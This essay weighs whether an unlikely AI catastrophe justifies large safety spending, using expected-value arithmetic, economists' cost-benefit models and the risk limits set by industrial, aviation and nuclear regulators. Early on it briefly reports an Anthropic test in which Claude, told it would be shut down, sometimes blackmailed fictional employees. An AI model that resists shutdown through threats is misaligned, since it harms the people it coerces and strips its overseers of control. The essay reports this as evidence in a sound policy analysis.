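# Does an Unlikely AI Catastrophe Justify Serious Spending on Safety?

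## What it means to say a bad outcome is not the most likely one

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often say that it will probably do a great deal of good but could still cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse. People disagree about how much spending on safety that possibility justifies. Some of the disagreement is about AI, and the rest is about the older, more general question of what anyone should do about a terrible outcome they do not expect to happen.

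Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, takes a careful version of this position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026). He rejects the notion that AI misalignment is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but calls it "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening". He adds that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to bear significant costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay to Fortune readers more for its remedies than for its warnings.

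When Amodei writes "from first principles," he is answering theorists who argue that any capable system, trained on enough different tasks, will learn to seek power because power helps with nearly all of them. He thinks this argument is too abstract to settle how real systems behave. His objection is a reason not to be sure of disaster, but he puts no number on the probability in that passage.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that the people who built or run it did not intend, but writers use the word loosely. The philosopher Toby Ord gave "unaligned" AI about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) within a hundred years. The blogger MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, could not tell what the figure covered. It might include only AI that does not try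 to do what its operators want, or also AI that tries and makes a disastrous mistake, or even AI that faithfully obeys a malicious operator. Amodei has in mind AI that goes against its operators, and he treats its use by terrorists or dictators as a separate danger. His evidence comes from tests. In one, Anthropic's researchers told Claude they were going to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown switch. Critics call such set-ups artificial. The tests show that the behaviour can arise, but not how often it would in ordinary use.

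### Unlikely, not worth preventing, not going to happen

People often confuse three claims about misalignment. "Misalignment is unlikely" is a claim about probability. "Misalignment is not worth preventing" is a claim about what to do, and it also depends on how bad the harm would be, what prevention costs and whether prevention works. "Misalignment will not happen" is a flat prediction, which a low probability alone does not justify.

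Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, gives two examples of how people treat unlikely outcomes. Before the 2016 US election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29 percent chance of winning. Most people took this to mean that Trump would lose, and the result shocked them. Alexander also once surveyed a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whose regular users had paid to have their brains frozen after death in the hope that someone would later revive them. The regulars put the chance of success at 12 percent, while a control group with no interest in the procedure put it at 15 percent. The regulars were, if anything, slightly less hopeful, but many of them thought the chance was worth paying for. The survey was informal, and Alexander allows that both numbers may be far too high, but it shows that people with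 similar estimates can act very differently.

Alexander applies the same point to the coronavirus. On 20 February 2020, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave only a 3 percent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, and it did. Alexander forgives the forecast but not the officials and journalists who heard "probably not" and advised against preparing. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrongly predicted that February that the virus likely would not become a nightmare pandemic, but she followed this with an article that rightly urged readers to stock up on food and supplies.

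### The most likely outcome and the average one

Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 70 percent chance of turning out well, a 20 percent chance of a mixed result and a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and that we can score each outcome on a single scale.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 70% | +100 | +70 |
| Mixed | 20% | −10 | −2 |
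| Catastrophic | 10% | −1,000 | −100 |
| Average | | | −32 |

The most likely outcome is good by a wide margin, but the average outcome is bad. Expected loss is the sum of each harm's size multiplied by its probability. Here it is 102, and the catastrophe accounts for 100 of that. Russian roulette is similar. With one bullet in six chambers, the player will most likely be fine, but the cosmologist Martin Rees still called it a "blazingly foolish" gamble for anyone who values their life, a line repeated in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020).

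The average in the table depends on scoring the catastrophe at −1,000. Scoring it at −100 instead raises the average to +58. A person who thinks the worst case would be bad but recoverable can therefore agree with every probability in the table and still reach a different conclusion.

The rule for deciding about a particular precaution follows from the same arithmetic. Let p0 be the probability of the harm without the precaution, p1 the probability with it, L the loss if the harm occurs and C the cost of the precaution. The precaution is worth taking if

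(p0 − p1) × L > C.

Suppose a safety measure lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 percent and raises the chance of a good outcome from 70 to 71 percent. The loss L, the difference in value between a good outcome and a catastrophic one, is 1,100 points, so the measure is worth adopting if its cost C is below 11 points. C includes more than money, such as any delay to a useful medicine. Someone who considered only the most likely outcome would see no reason to adopt the measure, because that outcome is good with or without it.

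A low p0 limits what a precaution can be worth, because it can't remove more risk than exists. But a precaution can also fail the test when p0 is high, if it barely changes the probability. The left side of the inequality can then be small even when L is large.

American law has used a version of this since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand decided *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* for the Second Circuit. A barge called the Anna C had broken loose in New York harbour, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sunk with her cargo of flour. The bargee, the man in charge of her, had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Hand held that an owner's duty depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the injury. He did not ask whether the barge would probably break loose. He also did not demand every possible precaution. He required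 someone aboard only during working hours in daylight, because the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". A precaution can also reduce the loss, L, instead of the probability, p. Hand accepted that the bargee could not have kept the barges from breaking loose, but he could have found the leak and called nearby tugs, whose pumps would have kept the Anna C afloat.

### A smoke alarm

We can apply the rule to house fires. According to the National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries*, someone in the United States reports a home fire every 96 seconds, or about 329,000 times a year. Wealth in America's *134.8 Million Households* gives the Census Bureau's count of 134.8 million households, so about one household in 410 reports a fire in a given year. On average, 8.9 of every 1,000 such fires end in a death. Any one household can therefore be nearly certain that no one in it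 will die in a home fire this year.

Chatham County's *Fall back, spring into fire safety* also reports that the death rate per 1,000 fires is about 60 percent lower in homes with working smoke alarms, and that 59 percent of home fire deaths occur where there is no alarm or the alarm fails. Together, these figures imply roughly 14 deaths per 1,000 fires without a working alarm and 6 with one. A household's chance of a fire death in a single year is then about 35 in a million without an alarm (p0) and 14 in a million with one (p1). US agencies value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, so the alarm is worth about $210 a year. It costs perhaps $20 and lasts about ten years.

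That estimate somewhat overstates the alarm's value, because households that keep a working alarm probably take other precautions too, and those account for part of the 60 percent gap. But even if the alarm produced only a tenth of the gap, it would be worth $21 a year against a cost of $2.

The same household might next consider sprinklers. Because it already has an alarm, its annual risk of a fire death starts at 14 in a million. Even a perfect sprinkler system could therefore prevent no more than about $140 a year in expected deaths, though it would also limit injuries and damage. Sprinklers cost far more than alarms, so whether to buy them is no longer obvious. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of Residential Fire Sprinkler Systems* (Butry, Brown and Fuller, 2007), written for the US government, addressed this question by estimating the expected present value of the net benefits.

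### Risk before and after precautions

Baseline risk is the probability of a harm if nobody does anything more to prevent it. Residual risk is the probability that remains after the planned precautions. In the fire example, the residual risk after the alarm is the baseline risk for the sprinklers. Confusing the two can lead people to argue that safety work is unnecessary because a forecast is reassuring, when the forecast already assumes that a lot of that work will be done.

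Amodei's optimism could be misread as a reason not to act. He thinks the odds are good "if we act decisively and carefully", so he is describing the risk that remains after precautions are taken. Similarly, a patient who is told she will recover if she finishes her antibiotics still has reason to take them. Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, at one in six, and he had already allowed for substantial efforts to reduce it. He thought the risk would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual. We can't learn much from the one-in-six figure alone about whether those efforts are worth making, because that depends on the difference between the two estimates.

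A forecast of low residual risk is a fair argument against precautions beyond the planned ones. It can also be fair to argue that the planned ones do very little and that the baseline risk, p0, was low all along, but that claim needs its own evidence. Ord makes a related distinction about climate change. His estimate of the danger fell partly because countries had cut emissions below what business as usual would have produced, and partly because scientists had learned that extreme sensitivity to carbon dioxide was less likely than they had feared. The emissions cuts reduced the danger, while the finding about sensitivity showed that it had been smaller than people thought. A finding of that kind does weaken the case for spending.

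In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published two projections for the Ebola epidemic in Liberia and Sierra Leone. The first was about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after a correction for underreporting, "without additional interventions or changes in community behavior" (CDC, *Questions and Answers*, 2014). In the second, the epidemic could have almost ended by late January if by December 70 percent of patients were in treatment centres, or cared for at home in ways that made them less likely to infect others (ABC7 News, *Ebola Could Infect 1.4 Million People by End of January*). On the day the projections came out, the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told reporters that the worst scenarios were unlikely to unfold (Avian Flu Diary, *MMWR*, 2014). His statement was consistent with the 1.4 million projection, which assumed that nobody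 would do more to stop the epidemic, because he expected that people would.

### When the harm does not come

The epidemic ended with about 30,000 cases, but the evidence doesn't show that the CDC's warning was a false alarm or that it saved a million people from infection. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, revisited the projection that Liberia would have about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October 2014 without further action. The actual number was 6,525. They estimated that treatment units alone had prevented 2,244 cases, a small part of the gap. Both authors worked at the CDC and used its model, so this is not an independent check. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, found that the choice of model affected whether the Liberian epidemic appeared to be slowing already,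 so some of the good outcome may have happened anyway. The CDC's history, *Ebola in West Africa*, credits the worst-case projections with helping to set off the international response. This is plausible, but the CDC is hardly a neutral judge of its own warnings.

The millennium bug is the more awkward case for people who issue warnings. Governments and companies spent heavily in the late 1990s on fixing software that stored years as two digits, and on 1 January 2000 very little broke. Many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax, but as Slate pointed out, the lack of failures is just as consistent with successful repairs. Doubters have a stronger argument in South Korea and Russia, which did little to prepare and avoided serious trouble. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* answers that software patches went out worldwide, so countries that did not prepare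 benefited from the work of those that did. That may well be right, but the world could still have spent too much, since a repair can be worth doing and cost more than necessary.

If a warning gave a disaster only a small chance, the disaster's failure to occur is weak evidence against the warning. Suppose one forecaster gave a disaster a 10 percent chance, a sceptic gave it 0.1 percent, and nobody took precautions. No disaster occurs. The forecaster had given that result a 90 percent chance and the sceptic 99.9 percent, so an observer who began evenly split between them should now favour the sceptic by about 53 to 47. It would take about 22 separate warnings of this kind, none followed by a disaster, to make the odds ten to one. If people did take precautions, the absence of a disaster is even weaker evidence against the warning.

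Almost nobody in the debate about AI disputes this arithmetic, but people disagree about what numbers to put into it and whether it is the right tool. Economists who use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, such as Charles Jones, find that even modest probabilities can justify very large spending. Safety engineers and the regulators of dams, aircraft and reactors often set a limit on how probable a disaster may be, whatever the most likely outcome. Some decision theorists hold that we should ignore risks below a certain probability. Sceptics object that nobody knows p0 for an AI catastrophe well enough to use it. Some researchers think the present course is likely to end in catastrophe, and so consider a warning like Amodei's much too mild.

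## The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

US agencies have an established way of pricing small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their own chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Evidence of what people would pay comes from surveys and from behaviour, mainly the extra wages people demand for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The figure applies to small changes in risk across many people, not to what any one person would accept in exchange for certain death.

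Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this price to AI. He assumes that if nobody spends anything on prevention, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction over roughly the next decade. That is well below the median of 5 percent or more that AI researchers gave in a large survey. At $10 million a life, a person should be willing to pay 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove that risk. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the payment protects perhaps forty remaining years of life and can be spread over ten or twenty years, so Jones arrives at 5 to 10 percent of income a year. He gives no weight to future generations.

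### From Covid to a formula

Jones starts from the Covid pandemic, when the United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP, largely because people stayed at home, and the disease killed about 0.3 percent of the population. If Americans gave up 4 percent of GDP over a risk of that size, a 1 percent risk seems to warrant at least as much. Jones grants that the analogy is loose. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount. The 0.3 percent is also the share who died despite the precautions, so it understates the danger people were trying to reduce. Chevalier (2025) comments on the paper in *Existential AI risk* and notes a difference that favors spending more. People who stayed home mainly protected themselves, while a country that pays for AI safety protects everybody else too.

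His model has one person standing in for the whole population. She divides her income, y, between consumption, c, and mitigation, x. Consumption gives her utility u(c) now. If she survives the danger she also gets V, the value of the rest of her life, discounted by a factor β because it lies in the future. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as she spends more. She picks x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

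She should move money into mitigation until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the utility she loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in extinction risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. If s is the share of income she spends on mitigation, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

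Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. This is a modest guess, since doubling the spending would cut a 1 percent risk only to about 0.993 percent. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives s ≈ 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

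The full calculation needs a curve for how the risk falls as spending grows. Jones assumes that no amount of money can remove half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. After n years' worth of GDP the risk is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^n.

In Jones's model, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. He then solves for the share of GDP the country should spend every year for ten years, varying his assumptions one at a time.

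| Assumption | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
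| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend can fall when spending is more effective, as the 80 percent row shows, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the reduction in risk.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent, the value of a life from between $5 million and $15 million, and the other uncertain quantities from similarly wide ranges. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs.

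In a third of the runs, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it, so that even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. At the baseline values, Jones puts the return on the first dollar at about three dollars. If the removable part of the risk were a fifth as large, or spending a fifth as effective, the return would drop to 60 cents and the country should spend nothing. It should also spend nothing if the risk were 0.1 percent. If spending a year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is 7.2 percent, but if it would remove only 15 percent, the best share is zero.

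The paper is a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2026). In the published abstract, Jones changed the horizon from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two" but kept the headline figures. In January 2026 he gave the same results to Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school: an average of about 8 percent, with a third of runs at zero.

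### Ten years of costs, counted once

The baseline level of spending nevertheless costs more than it is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year costs about $13,400 per person, or $134,000 over ten years. This lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. Even eliminating the risk would be worth only $100,000 per person.

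The equation seems to handle time incorrectly. The person in the model gives up consumption every year for ten years, but the equation includes the cost of only one of those years and the safety gained from all ten. The same mismatch appears in Jones's own explanation. He values all the risk that money could remove at 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158 percent of one year's GDP.

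If the cost counts in every year, the best share to spend at his baseline values is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Most of the simulated runs would probably give zero as well. The short formula also gives a smaller amount. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, it justifies spending 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 a person. That is 1.8 percent of one year's consumption, but spread over ten years it is 0.18 percent a year, or about $34 billion annually for the United States.

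This greatly weakens the headline figures but does less damage to the general case. The first dollar returns forty cents if the risk is 1 percent, but about two dollars if it is 5 percent. Even at 1 percent, it would break even if the first money spent were two and a half times as effective as Jones assumed. That is easy to believe, because people can fund the most promising projects first, whereas on his curve the first $100 billion does hardly more good than the tenth $100 billion.

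We can also calculate, without using the curve, how much a given sum would have to reduce the risk to be worth spending. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so reducing the extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth $340 billion. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $3.1 trillion and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 1 percent to about 0.91 percent. A single payment of $100 billion, which Jones called straightforward to justify in slides from August 2025, would have to cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.997 percent.

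*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) supports Jones's result on willingness to pay with a separate model, in which a planner acting for all of humanity compares futures with and without an AI takeover. The planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop AI capable of a takeover at all if the risk could not be brought to zero. Whether there are safety measures worth funding is a separate question.

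### A package with a price

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley ask whether the US government should buy a particular list of measures. They consider global catastrophes from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics that would kill at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war) to calculate a combined risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

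Their use of Ord's numbers could overstate or understate the risk. Some existential catastrophes leave people alive, so counting his whole figure for AI as mass death overstates the risk. But his figure is the risk that remains after expected efforts to reduce it, and the baseline risk without those efforts would be higher.

The package includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better laboratory safety, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The authors expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit is still $646 billion if the government pays everything up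 front, gets the whole benefit ten years later, and discounts it at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that US agencies use. With a 0.5 point reduction, which the authors think more likely, and less conservative financial assumptions, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or twenty times the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive.

AI accounts for a small part of the total cost, up to $10 billion. On the same severe assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0016 percentage points, or one chance in 65,000.

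The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to picture a thousand worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and to accept that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one of them. This makes the claim easier to grasp, but it is not evidence for it. On Jones's baseline curve, the same $400 billion would lower the risk by less than 0.005 points, so the two papers' estimates of risk reduction per dollar differ about twentyfold. Some of that gap is reasonable, since people know more about stopping pandemics than about controlling superhuman machines.

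### Why leave future generations out

Both papers could have reached larger numbers more easily by counting future generations. Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's distant future goes well, often argue that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. If they are right, almost any spending to prevent it is worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley share the concern but think democratic governments can't act on this argument, partly because many citizens don't believe it would be a terrible loss if future people never existed.

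They also object that a government that followed the argument consistently would pay extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stop working on technologies that posed only a very small danger, or build isolated underground colonies whose residents could restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would remove it from office. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would pay little more than is in their own interest, and US agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

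Shulman and Thornley say that little would be lost by relying on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the most effective measures pass that test and each one reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escape becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If an early-warning system had already halved the chance of an escape becoming a catastrophe, the same laboratories would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

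This reasoning works well for pandemics but is less secure for AI, where the most effective measure might be a long and costly slowdown that present citizens would not choose for their own sake. The authors think governments should spend whatever citizens are willing to give on goods that mainly help people in the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. At $5 a person each year, that is $1.65 billion a year.

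Two earlier writers made parts of this case. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, used the value of life to argue for spending on extreme risks in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Jason Matheny wrote in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) that human survival may "be a good requiring deliberate policies to protect", a remark that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes. Shulman and Thornley object that Matheny counted future generations when calculating a measure's cost per life saved, then compared that cost with what governments pay to save lives today. A government that funded everything this comparison favours would spend far more than most of its citizens would accept.

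### Does the price still hold when everyone dies?

The evidence behind the $10 million figure mostly concerns risks of around one in 10,000. A 1 percent risk is a hundred times larger, and few people could pay $100,000 to avoid it, however much they wanted to live. Jones accounts for this by assuming that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. The problem barely affects Shulman and Thornley's proposal, because their package lowers each American's risk by about 5.5 in 10,000 and costs about $1,200 a person over ten years, which is fairly close to the choices economists observe.

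Chevalier is more worried that Jones treats extinction as exactly as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths, when society may not see it that way. She tests this with asteroids, which can also destroy a city or a civilisation. By her rough estimate, US spending of about $3 billion on finding and deflecting them halved the chance of a strike that would devastate the country, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, which implies that the government valued each life at about $750,000, a tenth of what Jones would use. Yet in a 2023 poll, 60 percent of Americans said that defending against asteroids should be NASA's highest priority.

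If a life is valued at $750,000, the $400 billion package costs more than it is worth under the severe assumptions, because its benefit drops to about $70 billion. The $10 billion for AI could still be worth spending, but it would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 65,000.

The asteroid budget may not reflect what people want, though. A worker can get more safety by taking a safer job at lower pay, but a voter who wants better asteroid defence has to rely on Congress to fund it. Chevalier acknowledges that low spending may reflect the public's difficulty with small probabilities. I think wages are better evidence of what people would pay for their own survival, which is all either paper claims to measure. Someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths can treat that sum as a minimum.

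The result is closer under another official measure, the value that health economists often place on a year of healthy life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley calculate that the package would produce benefits of about $412 billion, just over its cost. At $50,000, an older American rule of thumb, the package's benefits would fall short of its cost, though they think many of the individual measures would still be worth funding.

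### What the money would buy

*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, a set of slides by Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has two question marks above Jones's 0.01 for effectiveness. The doubt is warranted, because Jones says only that the figure seems plausible, and his fuller model replaces it with a guess about what would happen if the country spent an entire year's GDP on AI safety, which no one has any experience of. But at the fuller model's baseline solution, effectiveness as first defined is 0.275, more than 27 times the cautious 0.01.

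Spending on safety could even increase the risk. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude), a forum post about Jones's paper, pointed out that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse. The economist Joshua Gans, who took part in the conference where Jones presented, argues in *i think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that its economic value is too high for that to happen. If he is right, most of the cost of safety is the benefits people give up while they wait, which a research budget doesn't include.

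More detailed models still depend on a guess, but about a different quantity. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company shifting computing power from customers to safety research. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 25 to 14 percent, but those numbers follow from Gan's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

Doubt about whether safety spending works is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 15.8 percent of GDP. It is a weaker reason to refuse a small programme, which would be worth its price even if it achieved very little, and would help show whether the spending works. If the first few billion dollars achieved nothing, that would count against spending the next hundred billion.

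### Who would pay

One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Lashkari estimates that all US investment in AI is about 1 percent of GDP and that US spending on climate change is 0.6 to 1.2 percent, so a country can spend on that scale to prevent a diffuse future harm. However, climate trends are easier to predict than those in AI, and the harms are more concrete.

Chevalier expects AI risk to be harder to address than asteroid risk. If the United States pays for research that makes AI safer, other countries benefit without paying and have little reason to contribute. If it holds back its AI industry instead, they may race ahead and increase the danger. She notes that the 2026 budgets kept funding for planetary defence but cut it for AI risk.

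Shulman and Thornley count only American lives and still find the smaller proposal worth funding, so the case for it holds even if every other country free-rides. Cooperation would justify spending more. On their severe assumptions, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could sensibly share the cost.

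The danger that rivals will race ahead is more serious, because it can cancel the safety that the money was meant to buy. Jones told Gilson that each company reasons that the others will carry on whatever it does, so it may as well carry on too. He has suggested taxing GPUs, the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and spending the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would raise the cost of racing only in the countries that adopted it.

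## How other fields treat unlikely disasters

When all ten years of costs are counted, Jones's baseline figures don't justify any spending to reduce a 1 percent chance of human extinction. A safety regulator would find that strange. Cost-benefit analysis identifies which precautions are worth their price, but it doesn't limit the danger that remains when precautions are expensive. Regulators of chemical plants, airliners and nuclear reactors do set a limit, and they expect whoever creates a danger to show that it is small enough. They require this even though an accident is almost never the most likely outcome.

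Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplaces and industrial sites, argued in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) that a pure comparison of costs and benefits overlooks hazards whose consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood of the risk being realised". Such a comparison also overlooks fairness, since a family living beside a chemical works has a claim to some minimum protection, however profitable the works.

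### The limits

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts risks of death into three regions. It regards a risk as unacceptable, whatever the benefits, if it exceeds 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker or 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public on whom someone else imposes it. It allows activities with such risks only for exceptional reasons. Below 1 in a million a year, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and usually requires no further action. Between these levels, people may tolerate the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided the operator keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.

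HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. The probability of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site should be no more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided, after improvements, that the danger to the neighbours was just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects what politicians once accepted. HSE describes its numbers as guidelines and says they rarely constrain industries, since most do far better. Construction workers, for example, had a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying at work in 1999–2000. In 2025 HSE was revising its guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles.

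The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how likely each failure of an airliner's systems can be. It calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, which is far smaller than the catastrophes people fear from AI. Under FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which explains how manufacturers can show that a design complies, a catastrophic failure must have a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less. A thousand airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years log 75 million hours in total, so a failure with exactly that probability has about a 7 percent chance of happening to any of them in that time.

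British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion limit while certifying Concorde. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so they wanted such faults to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic faults, which gave each fault a limit of one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA still uses this limit, but it also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. It does not accept a low calculated probability if experience shows that the failure can happen.

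The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took longer to settle on numbers. Hossein Nourbakhsh writes in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* that nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from a reactor until 1975. Before then, regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and insisted on strong containment. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and a presidential commission urged the NRC to state its safety objectives more clearly. In 1986 the NRC adopted a policy that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death for people living nearby. Americans have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit is about 1 in 2 million a year.

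Two simpler figures support this goal. In each year of a reactor's operation, the probability of severe damage to its core should be less than 1 in 10,000, and the probability of a large release of radioactive material should be less than 1 in a million. The NRC uses these figures to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, but not to license individual plants, because in 1990 the commissioners considered the calculations too uncertain for that. The staff tried for years to define a "large release", found that any workable definition made the goal far stricter than intended, and gave up in 1993.

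### Paying more than a precaution is worth

Under British law, an operator whose risk is below the ceiling may still have to reduce it further. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that an owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion between them". Two years earlier, in the barge case, Judge Learned Hand had given the two equal weight. The English judges favoured safety, and HSE thinks this bias should grow with the risk.

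HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for inspectors of hazardous sites, roughly quantifies the bias toward safety (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). An operator should still pay for a measure that costs up to about twice what its benefits are worth when the risk is already close to broadly acceptable, and the multiple rises to at least ten when the risk is close to the limit.

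Suppose a plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death every year, exactly at the limit, and a new valve would halve the risk for 20 years. The valve would prevent a tenth of a death on average. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support paying up to £100,000 for the valve. But the operator may have to pay £1 million. It can count lost production as part of the cost, but HSE ignores a company's size and finances when it judges what is disproportionate.

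### An AI estimate in the regulators' units

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. HSE's limits are probabilities of death per person per year, so his estimate has to be converted to an annual risk. If the chance is exactly 10 percent and the danger is the same every year, the chance of surviving all ten years is 0.9 and the chance of surviving any one of them is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895. The annual probability of extinction is then about 1.05 percent, which is also each person's own risk because extinction kills everybody.

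| Risk of death to one person | Probability per year | Multiple of the UK public limit |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable (HSE) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Limit for the public (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Limit for workers (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Jones's assumption, 1% over ten years | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
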